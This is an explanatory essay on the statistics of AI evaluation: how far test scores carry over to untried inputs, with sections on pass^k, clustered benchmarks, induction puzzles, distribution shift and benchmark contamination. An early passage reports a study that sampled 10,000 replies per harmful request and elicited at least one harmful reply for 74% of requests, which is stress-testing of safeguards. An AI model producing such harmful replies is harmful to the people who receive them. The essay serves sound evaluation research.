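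The zero-failure bound still holds, since it doesn't depend on the pattern of failures. The forecast reaches further because it assumes that the worst of the tried queries lie on the same line as the much worse ones still to come. Suppose a model always fails on sums of two numbers below 100 and is almost certain to get every other sum right. A random sample of 900 sums has a 91% chance of containing no small ones. The forecast would then show almost no risk, but a run of 90,000 sums would contain about nine failures. Jones and colleagues note that the forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the test. They checked the forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in scale, with the test queries and the later ones coming from the same source.

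Measuring a tiny probability for even one query can take thousands of replies. Angell and colleagues reduce that number with importance sampling. They sample from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each reply by how much less (or more) likely the original model was to produce it. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many replies.

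They also showed why testing one reply per query can mislead. They put 313 harmful requests to a small Llama model from Meta. The model gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them when it chose the most likely token at every step. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, the model gave at least one harmful reply to 74%.

### Several attempts at the same task

The 74% is in effect a pass@k for harmful replies, with k equal to 10,000. If a model succeeds at a task with probability s on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

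pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

pass^k = s^k

Nobody knows s exactly, so testers estimate both quantities from n attempts of which c succeeded. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks that introduced pass^k, gives these formulas, in which C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a model gets a sum right on 12 of 20 attempts, and the tester wants to estimate how it would do on five attempts. There are 15,504 ways to pick five of the 20 attempts. All five are successes in 792 of them, and all five are failures in 56. The estimate of pass^5, the chance that all five attempts succeed, is therefore 792/15,504, or 5.1%. The estimate of pass@5, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 1 − 56/15,504, or 99.6%. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power gives a higher estimate of pass^5, 0.6^5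 or 7.8%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that this shortcut gives too high an answer on average, because taking a power magnifies overestimates of the success rate more than underestimates.

For a whole benchmark, testers calculate these figures for each task and then average them. Two models with the same average score can get very different results.

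| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 50% chance on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Always solves half the tasks and never the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A real model's chance of success varies from task to task, and on some tasks it is neither 0 nor 100%. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If it had had the same chance on every task, it would have solved only about 0.03% of them all 20 times, so its successes must have been heavily concentrated in tasks that it almost always got right. Qwen3.8-27B was much less consistent, solving 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% all 20 times.

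A high pass@k is evidence that a model can produce a right answer given repeated attempts. That is useful to a programmer who can run the code and keep the version that works. The shopkeeper needs a high pass^k because the till passes each total straight to a customer. Neither figure measures performance on tasks that the tester left out. Milletarì and Kundu note that extra attempts can make the score on a fixed benchmark arbitrarily precise without reducing uncertainty about other tasks.

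### Why fifty variants are not fifty questions

Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the point with simulated results for 20 tasks, each attempted 20 times. Treating the 400 results as separate pieces of evidence gave the average score a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 2.5 percentage points. The correct figure for a claim about tasks in general was 7.3 points, because the tasks differed a lot in difficulty and there were only 20 of them.

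The same thing happens when a benchmark contains groups of similar questions. Suppose there are g groups with m questions in each. Let v be the variance of the success rate between groups, and q the average variance of results within a group. The variance of the average score is then

v/g + q/(gm)

Adding questions to the existing groups reduces only the second term. Survey statisticians describe the loss with a number called the design effect, which is how many times larger the variance is than it would be if all the questions were independent:

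design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here r is v/(v + q), the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. If r is 0, questions in the same group are no more alike than questions in different groups, and grouping does not make the estimate less precise. If r is 1, the model gets all the questions in a group right or all of them wrong, so each group counts as one question.

A benchmark might have 100 templates, each a word problem with blanks for the names and numbers, and 50 variants of each template. If r is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, and the 5,000 items are equivalent to about 460 independent ones. For a model that scores 80%, a tester who ignored the grouping would report a margin of error of 1.1 percentage points when the true margin is 3.6. Adding another 50 variants of every template would raise the equivalent number of independent items only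 from about 460 to 480. Adding another 100 templates instead, with 50 variants each, would double it.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured the effect on three benchmarks using models from Anthropic. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM consists of school mathematics problems translated into several languages. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

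| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Correct standard error ÷ naive one | Worth in independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

The size of the correction varies too much to guess from the number of questions. Many evaluators leave out error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for calculating them.

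Grouping also affects the zero-failure bound. The 300 sums all share one wording, so n is 300 for a claim about other sums in that wording, but only 1 for a claim about other wordings. With n = 1, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/1), or 95%. Even if the tester had picked that wording at random from all the equivalent ones, the perfect score would be compatible with failure in almost 95% of them.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

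Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. Suppose an experimenter times 50 people reading 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and finds that they read the nouns faster. A standard test shows that the difference is too large to attribute to the choice of people. The experimenter still can't conclude that people read nouns faster than verbs in general, because these 20 nouns may happen to be easy ones, and another 20 might reverse the result. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark coined the term "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" for the mistake of allowing for chance in the selection of people while treating the sampled words as if they were the whole language.

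The fallacy can produce many false discoveries. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real difference to find. In extreme cases, the usual tests indicated a difference at least ten times as often as they should have.

An AI tester commits the fallacy by running two models on 100 templates, calculating the error as if no other templates existed, and then claiming that one model is better at word problems. The calculation would be fine if the claim were only about those 100 templates. NIST calls accuracy on the tested items benchmark accuracy, and accuracy across the wider population of similar items generalized accuracy.

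The usual remedy is a mixed model, a statistical model that mixes two kinds of effect. A fixed effect is something the researcher wants to measure, such as the difference that altering a question makes. A random effect is variation that comes with the particular items in the sample. For the templates, a simple version is

log-odds of a right answer = overall level + effect of altering the question + difficulty of this template

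The analysis treats the template difficulties as draws from a wider population of templates, so 50 wrong answers to variants of one hard template don't count as 50 separate signs of weakness. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, applied a model of this form to GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark with this 100-by-50 design, and found a statistically significant change in only 8 of 20 language models. They also repeated the analysis on 2,000 resampled sets of templates, keeping or dropping each template together with all its variants.

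### Where benchmark questions come from

All of these calculations assume that the test questions were drawn at random, but for most benchmarks they were not chosen that way. Miller openly asks readers to suppose that the questions come from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. Milletarì and Kundu likewise call independent sampling of tasks a modelling assumption, and say that the way people build benchmarks does not guarantee it.

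Li and colleagues, for example, wrote their business tasks from templates of common office requests, then removed those with ambiguous goals or outcomes that a program could not check. Real customers send plenty of ambiguous requests. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. An error bar on either benchmark applies, at best, to further tasks or questions that the same people would have written and kept.

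Some testers can sample from real inputs. The shopkeeper, for example, could draw 300 sums at random from last month's receipts, and the zero-failure bound would then hold for last month's trade. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly take test queries from past usage or a small trial release. They add that users may find new uses for a model, and that people trying to misuse it may adapt their queries to its behaviour.

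## When tried and untried inputs are of the same kind

If a shopkeeper tests a model on a random sample of last month's receipts and then relies on it next month, he assumes that next month's sums will be like last month's. Many testers must make a similar assumption from the start because they can't sample from the target domain. They try some inputs and judge that the others are similar enough for the results to carry over.

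Any two inputs are alike in some ways and different in others. The sum 4817 + 396 has the same answer as 396 + 4817, the same digits as 4817 − 396, and the same number of carries as 2568 + 754. The tester has to decide which of these similarities affect whether the model answers correctly, and the results so far are consistent with many different choices.

### Quus and grue

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke used an invented operation called "quus" to show how little a finite record of sums settles. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* explains, quus agrees with addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5:

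x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" this person has always meant quus, an operation that matches addition on every sum the person has done before but gives 5 for this one. The person's past sums therefore cannot refute the sceptic. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke's explanation: "I gave myself only a finite number of examples instantiating this function."

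Kripke asked what makes it true that a person means one thing rather than another, and *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011) presents the example as an argument against the possibility of meaning. A tester can ignore that question and consider only prediction. If the 57 in the definition of quus is changed to 10,000, a model that computes quus would get all 300 of the tester's sums right and then answer 5 to 10,000 + 1.

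Ordinary software can handle some inputs correctly and fail on larger ones of the same kind. A Java program that stores whole numbers in 32 bits adds two positive numbers correctly until the total passes 2,147,483,647, and then gives a negative answer. Programmers expect this failure because they know how the computer stores numbers, but they could not have worked it out from a list of smaller sums.

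Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about evidence in 1955. He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit this evidence equally well, but emeralds first examined after the date would be green under one description and blue under the other. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green", so the date in our definition of "grue" does not show that the word is artificial.

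Test results can follow a grue-like pattern too. If a benchmark's answers leaked into a model's training data, the model may get the older items right and the newer ones wrong, and its results on the older items would look the same as those of a skilled model. Goodman argued that people are right to prefer "green" to "grue" because they have used "green" in many successful predictions. This argument helps less with language models, since people have had only a few years to find out which categories predict the models' behaviour.

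### What the no-free-lunch theorems add

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s, formalise the idea that data alone favour no prediction. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who predicts each morning for three days whether their oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. There are eight possible histories. Any method predicts all three days correctly in one history, two days in three histories, one day in three histories, and no days in the remaining one. If the eight histories are equally likely, every method is right half the time on average, so expecting the next bowl to be like the last one does no better than expecting the opposite.

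The same reasoning applies to the 100 million sums, which a model could get right or wrong in 2^100,000,000 different patterns. Someone who thought all the patterns equally likely would still give the model an even chance on each remaining sum after seeing 300 successes.

The person who treated all those patterns as equally likely was close to certain of a 50% failure rate before the test began, because in nearly all of them the model gets almost exactly half the sums right. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that this starting point amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and they see no good reason to adopt it. The tester in the previous section also claimed to have no opinion, but treated every failure *rate* as equally likely and ended up 95% sure that the rate was below 1%.

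The theorems don't undermine the bound for random samples either, because that bound holds for each pattern separately. A model that fails on half the sums, whichever half, would get all 300 sums in a random sample right about once in 10^90 tests.

According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, the theorems establish that any method for making predictions from data must have an inductive bias, meaning a tendency to expect some patterns more than others. They add that many standard methods take this bias as an explicit input and can be justified relative to it. A tester could do the same by stating, for example, that a model's accuracy on sums of this size depends only on the number of carries. Given that assumption, the 300 results are good evidence about the other sums, and anyone who doubts the conclusion knows which assumption to challenge. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch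 theorems?* (2020), even choosing between methods by trying them on fresh data corresponds to a bias of this kind.

### Equivalence classes in software testing

Software testers often divide a program's possible inputs into classes that they expect it to handle in the same way, then try one or a few inputs from each. Goodenough and Gerhart set out a theory of this in 1975, using conditions from both the program and its specification to define the classes. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class homogeneous if the program either succeeds on all its members or fails on all of them, in which case one test is enough for the whole class.

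One of their examples is a program that takes the lengths of a triangle's sides and reports whether the triangle is equilateral, isosceles or scalene. A tester might put all equilateral triangles in one class and try sides of 5, 5 and 5. Even if the program answers correctly, it may still get 7, 7 and 7 wrong.

The tester could guarantee homogeneous classes by grouping inputs by both the right answer and the program's answer. Hamlet and Taylor call this grouping "in principle perfect but perfectly useless for testing". Anyone who knew the classes would already know every mistake the program makes.

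Real classes are less than perfect, so Hamlet and Taylor asked how much they help. As with the random sums, n random tests of a program with failure rate θ reveal at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^n. If the tester instead makes nᵢ random tests in each class i, where the failure rate is θᵢ, the probability is

1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … , with one factor for each class.

They compared the two in simulations, extending earlier work by Duran and Ntafos. In one case, 32 random tests found failures as often as 25 tests spread over 25 classes. Across many variations of the simulation, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as testing by class, and making the classes more homogeneous changed little. Testing by class had a clear advantage when a small class, which random tests would rarely hit, had a high failure rate. The model that gets every sum of two numbers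 below 100 wrong is an example. A random test would probably miss the fault, but a tester who gives small sums their own class will find it with one test from that class.

Hamlet and Taylor therefore recommend classes based on suspicion, such as the parts of a program that the least experienced programmer wrote. These classes are good for finding faults, but once programmers have fixed those faults, passing the same tests gives little reason for confidence. They estimate that passing one test in each of 100 classes shows only that a program's failure rate is probably below about 1 in 25. Passing 100 random tests would show roughly the same, since a program that fails 4% of the time would pass all 100 less than 2% of the time.

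The estimate is low because it is calculated without assuming that the classes are homogeneous. A tester with good reason to think they are nearly homogeneous could justify a much higher estimate.

### What a coverage figure measures

Testers often report the share of classes from which they have tried at least one input. For statement coverage, each class is the set of inputs that make the program run a particular line of code, so 90% coverage means that the tests ran 90% of the lines. The figure would be the same if the program handled one input in each class correctly and all the others incorrectly. The results may therefore give evidence about much less than 90% of the target domain.

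Line counts are almost useless for a language model, because nearly every prompt runs the same code with different numbers. Testers have to define classes by features of the task, and the choice of features matters. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, group test items by the information supplied, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it and the required form of answer. In one case, further training cut a model's score on a reasoning benchmark by nearly half. Grouping the items by form of answer showed that the model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because the developers had accidentally stopped training it to produce the token that ends a reply. Correcting this raised the score from 25 to 66. A tester who grouped the items only by kind of reasoning might have concluded that the model had become worse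 at reasoning.

Older evidence suggests that input classes designed by people can give some information about untried inputs. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, point out that one wrong output counts as a bug in ordinary software, whereas testers of machine learning usually measure a failure rate for each class. They trained 100 small models to tell favourable reviews of home and kitchen products from unfavourable ones. The models were about equally accurate on those reviews, but their accuracy differed on ten other kinds, such as film reviews. Scores on classes such as "contains a negation" improved predictions of accuracy for five of the ten kinds. Scores on randomly chosen groups of reviews didn't give a similar improvement.

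### Four versions of an easy task

*Humanity's First Exam* directly tests whether current models treat near-identical tasks alike. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, some in text alone and some with images. Kelly and colleagues wrote one prompt for each family, then made three variants by changing names, order or visual details while keeping the logic and difficulty the same. The right answer may change, so the variants are altered items rather than equivalent prompts. In one family, which shows words in coloured letters, the four prompts ask for the colours of the second letter of every word, the third letter of every word, all the vowels, and the second consonant of every word.

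Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times on 18 models, without tools. From the six results they estimated pass@4 and pass^4 for each prompt, then combined the four prompts in a family:

family pass@4 = 1 − (1 − pass@4 of prompt 1) × … × (1 − pass@4 of prompt 4)

family pass^4 = pass^4 of prompt 1 × … × pass^4 of prompt 4

Family pass@4 is the chance of at least one success in 16 runs, four for each prompt, and family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 succeed. If a model gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right, the prompt with the mistake has a pass^4 of 5/15, so family pass^4 is only 33%.

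Every model scored at least 98.5% on family pass@4. The table gives results for five of them on the stricter measures. The last column is the single-prompt pass^4 score raised to the fourth power, which is what family pass^4 would be if failures on different prompts were independent.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^4, single prompt | Family pass^4 | Family pass^4 if failures were unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
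| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 8% |

(Refusals count as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% on family pass^4 without its refusals and a few other runs that produced no answer.)

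If the families were homogeneous, so that a model always solved all four prompts or never solved any, family pass^4 would equal pass^4 for single prompts, which is 93.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Its actual family pass^4 is 80.5%, much closer to the 77% expected if failures were independent. Across the 12 best models, the correlation within families was between 0.09 and 0.20. By the design-effect formula, the 544 prompts therefore give as much information as about 340 to 430 independent prompts, compared with 136 if the families had been homogeneous.

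In 61% to 85% of the families with any failed run, depending on the model, the model answered three of the four prompts correctly all six times and failed at least once on the other. Random slips account for only part of this, because about half the shortfall in family pass^4, averaged over all 18 models, came from prompts that a model got wrong every time.

Different models also tended to fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, and 78 of its 108 runs were wrong. The other three prompts had only 11 failures in 324 runs. Across all families where at least three models failed, the worst prompt accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt.

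### Whose idea of the same task?

A shared failure could mean that the answer key is wrong or the prompt is ambiguous. Kelly and colleagues checked for such problems and removed 115 families. In a later audit, another model rated only 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct. People attempted only the first prompt in each family, so the claim that the variants are equally easy for humans rests on the writers' judgement, though models did about as well on the variants as on the originals.

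If the answer keys are mostly right, some prompts have a feature that makes them hard for many models and that the prompt writers did not treat as a difference in kind. That feature may be an object partly hidden behind another, since hidden or overlapping objects contributed to 16% of the failures. Models may well succeed or fail together on certain classes of input, but the families that people drew up don't closely match those classes.

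Kelly and colleagues take the near-perfect scores on family pass@4 as evidence that models rarely lack the underlying capability. That follows only if each family tests a single capability. A model that always solves three prompts in a family and always fails the fourth may lack a capability that only the fourth requires.

How hard people found a prompt was also a poor guide to how well models would do on it. People did worst on the mathematical and verbal prompts and best on the visual ones, and the models did the reverse. Across 19 narrower task types, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Among the prompts in the benchmark, models scored 89% on those that all four human testers had solved and 93% on those that one tester had missed.

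When a model fails nearly everything, its failure on one item can predict failure on similar items. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, gave models 17 visual tasks, such as tracing a tangled rope, with five items for each. People averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of the models, solved 9 of the 85 items and scored zero on 11 of the tasks. Anyone who saw it fail one item could safely predict that it would fail another from the same task, but the prediction would be nearly as safe for an item from a different task. Nine successes scattered at random over the 85 items would, on average, leave between nine and ten tasks with none, so these results hardly show that items within a task behave alike.

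### What the choice of prompts does to the inference

Kelly and colleagues kept a first prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four runs, and they applied a similar rule to the variants with seven models. The scores therefore can't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Of the 18 models in the results, 16 came out after the writers had finished the prompts, so nobody chose the prompts because those 16 failed them, though they may still share weaknesses with the models used for selection.

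The selection also affects what "weakly predicts" means. Suppose a model fails 6% of the prompts and the correlation within families is 0.15. After one failure, the chance of failing another prompt in the same family is 0.06 + 0.15 × 0.94, or about 20%. Now suppose that for every family in the benchmark, everyday use includes nine others on which the model never fails. The overall failure rate drops to 0.6%, but the chance of a second failure after a first is still 20%. A single failure would then raise the expected failure rate on similar inputs more than thirtyfold, instead of about threefold, and would be a serious warning about them.

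Selecting the variants has the opposite effect. The writers kept only variants that some model also failed, so an ordinary variant of a failed prompt may be easier. They found four such variants for 315 of 321 first prompts. This suggests that failures are seldom confined to a single prompt, though people who keep rewriting a question until a model fails will often succeed.

### How people generalise from a model's answers

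Most users judge what else a model can do from a few answers they have seen, not by computing correlations. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of this, using questions from 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

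For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. A small language model could predict fairly well which pairs would lead to a change. It predicted that people were more likely to revise an estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). In one example, a correct answer to a simple question about colours made little difference to expectations about a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to change them. That would be sensible with a human student, because someone who can't answer the easy question probably can't answer the hard one.

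With language models, such expectations can be wrong even when the questions are very similar. Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which position one footballer was playing after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle about another player, but it got that one wrong.

Vafa and colleagues used the predictor to estimate how well people's expectations would match the results of eight models. If people used a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 came out best. If they used it only when 99% sure, GPT-4 came out last, because its good answers made people too confident in it on other questions. The scores at that level were close, between 0.379 and 0.392, and all these models are now old, but the explanation does not depend on the particular models. A model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus,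 but not the simpler single-variable calculus, would get more questions right than one that can do only arithmetic. Yet its users might make more mistakes, because they would trust it with all of calculus.

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants also expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites work by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that whatever is hard for humans is hard for a language model. In the 2026 experiment *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, people revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the right direction as they worked on a task, but only about half as far as the evidence warranted.

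*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether errors on easy tasks put people off an AI tool more than errors on hard ones. Each of 577 Americans watched a tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the errors had been on easy diagrams and 25 when they had been on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a questionnaire, though, errors on easy diagrams lowered people's expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard ones.

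If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate participants had just seen, each attempt would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. Their bids fell by much less. Caution may explain some of this, and so may having to write their own prompts.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept a tool whose strengths differ from a person's as long as they can learn where it fails. Calculators, for example, are far better than people at arithmetic and useless at conversation, and nobody finds this confusing. The errors in the experiment also followed a simple rule, falling either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. In *Humanity's First Exam*, by contrast, someone who has seen a model solve three prompts in a family has little way of telling whether it will solve the fourth.

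## Distribution shift between the test and the use

Even if a tester correctly groups together inputs that a model handles alike, the test score can mislead, because users may send those groups in different proportions from the test. A difference between the inputs in a test and those in the target domain is called a distribution shift. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives three conditions that together justify using a benchmark score to estimate performance on new inputs. The test items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them, they must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. Even then, the estimate applies only to new inputs from that distribution.

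### Covariate shift and concept shift

Suppose a model checks whether the total on a bill is correct. If customers start to send longer bills, the mix of inputs changes but the right verdict on any particular bill does not. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If the government raises sales tax from 20% to 21%, the same bill may be correct before the change and wrong after it. This is called concept shift. If x is an input and y is its right answer, covariate shift changes p(x), the frequency of each input, but not p(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input. Concept shift changes p(y | x).

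A tester can correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to the items that are commoner in use than in the test. If cᵢ is 1 when the model gets item i right and 0 when it gets it wrong, then

accuracy in use ≈ (1/n) × the sum of w(xᵢ) × cᵢ over the n test items

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_test(x)

Say the model is right about 98% of short bills and 60% of long ones. Of the 1,000 bills in the test, 90% are short, but only half the bills in use are short.

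| | Short bills | Long bills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Right answers | 882 | 60 | 942 |
| Weight | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.556 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | |
| Weighted right answers | 490 | 300 | 790 |

The model scores 94.2% on the test and should score 79% in use, though nothing about the model has changed. The correction raises the margin of error from about 1.3 percentage points to about 4.8, because half of the estimate now depends on only 100 long bills.

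The calculation assumes that the long bills in the test are like the long bills in use. If customers' long bills are handwritten and the test's are not, weighting by length will not measure how well the model handles handwriting.

Reweighting fails if the test has no long bills, because their weight would be 0.5 divided by zero. The tester would know that the model gets 98% of short bills right, but its accuracy in use could be anything from 49%, if it got every long bill wrong, to 99%, if it got them all right. In Mohsenvand's addition test, no reweighting of the results on sums of up to 100 digits could have predicted Gemini 4 Argon's errors on thousand-digit sums.

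With concept shift, the tester has to correct the answer key before any weighting makes sense, because after the tax change the old answers are wrong for some bills.

### A limit on how much worse things can get

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a limit on a model's error in a new domain, for tasks with yes-or-no answers. Leaving out the allowance for a finite sample, it is

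error in use ≤ error in the test + D + λ

Both extra terms refer to the set of all rules that a model of the given type could learn. Any two of these rules, h and h′, will disagree about some inputs. D is the largest difference, for any pair, between how often they disagree in the test and how often they disagree in use:

D = max over h, h′ of | P_test(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) − P_use(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) |

The other term, λ, is the lowest total error, test and use added together, that any single rule in the set achieves:

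λ = min over h of [ error_test(h) + error_use(h) ]

The proof uses the rule with the lowest total error, h*. When the model is wrong in use, either it disagrees with h* or h* is wrong too, so the model's error in use is at most its rate of disagreement with h* plus the error of h*, both measured in use. By the definition of D, the two disagree at most D more often in use than in the test. In the test, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their test errors. Adding these up gives the bound.

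The test error on the bills is 5.8%. D is at most 40 percentage points, because the share of long bills rises from 10% to 50% and nothing else changes. If some rule gets every bill right, λ is zero, and the bound is 45.8%. The true error in use is 21%, so the bound holds but is very loose.

A tester can estimate D, but not λ, by collecting inputs from the new domain without knowing the right answers. If a tax change reverses the right verdict on 10% of bills, every rule is wrong about those bills either before or after the change, so λ is at least 10%. The bound is therefore reassuring only if there is already reason to think that one rule works in both domains. It is also of little use for very flexible models. If the set of rules includes two that agree on everything in the test and disagree on most of what users send, D is close to 1 and the bound allows almost any error.

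Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that human affairs never settle into a stable pattern, so the inputs in use will always differ from those in training, and even an excellent test score "provides no guarantee as to future performance". They are right that there is no guarantee, but performance will not necessarily be poor. Some shifts reduce it greatly and others hardly at all, so the effect of a particular shift has to be measured by experiment.

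### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

The best-known experiment of this kind concerns ImageNet, a benchmark in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Researchers had compared models on the same test images for years, and many suspected that the models had become fitted to those images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. It fell by 3 to 15 points on a similarly rebuilt test for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes.

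Models ranked in nearly the same order on the new test sets as on the old ones. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They had asked online workers which images showed a given class, and when they kept only images that nearly all the workers had picked, models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test.

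In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the 11.7-point fall in accuracy to the way the new images were matched to the old ones. Only a few workers had judged each image, so some unclear images looked clear by chance and got into the new test. After the team corrected for this, only 3.6 points remained unexplained. The researchers who built the new test had tried carefully to repeat the old one, but they had still introduced a shift large enough to matter and had not found its cause.

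John Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same regularity in many other kinds of data, including satellite images and photographs of wild animals. In *Accuracy on the Line*, they plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, stretching both scales to spread out the scores near 0 and 100%. The points often fell close to a straight line, whatever the models' design or amount of training. This pattern is far more regular than the bound of Ben-David and colleagues would suggest. Where the pattern holds, a tester who knows the line can forecast a new model's accuracy under the shift from its ordinary test score.

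The line describes only the models that researchers plotted, and other models can depart from it. OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from images and captions on the web, scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the same as a standard model trained on ImageNet's own labels. CLIP did better than the standard model on the rebuilt test, by 70.1% to 64.3%, and on sketches of the same kinds of object, by 60.2% to 25.2%.

Miller and colleagues also reported cases in which the pattern was weak, such as some artificially corrupted images and a set of tissue slides from different hospitals. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports real data on which models that did better on the familiar test did worse under the shift. This can happen when a feature, such as the colour of one hospital's stain, improves a model's predictions at the familiar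 hospitals but causes errors at a new one. Models that rely more on the feature then do better on the test and worse at the new hospital. Teney and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed such cases because they compared too narrow a range of models.

### Items the model has already seen

Contamination is also a distribution shift, because the test contains items from the model's training data and the use does not. Suppose 40% of a benchmark's items were in the training data, and the model gets 95% of those right but only 60% of the others. It will score 74% on the benchmark and 60% in use. A tester who knew which items were in the training data could give those items zero weight, but testers rarely know. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies which concluded that no method of detecting contamination works reliably in all settings.

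SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether models could do real programming. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and must change the code to pass tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI released this version of SWE-bench in 2024, after engineers had checked the problems, and announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination and faulty tests as the reasons.

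The problems and their solutions were on public websites that many developers use for training data. OpenAI first became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter was added in about version 4.1 of the software, so the model was using knowledge of the later code.

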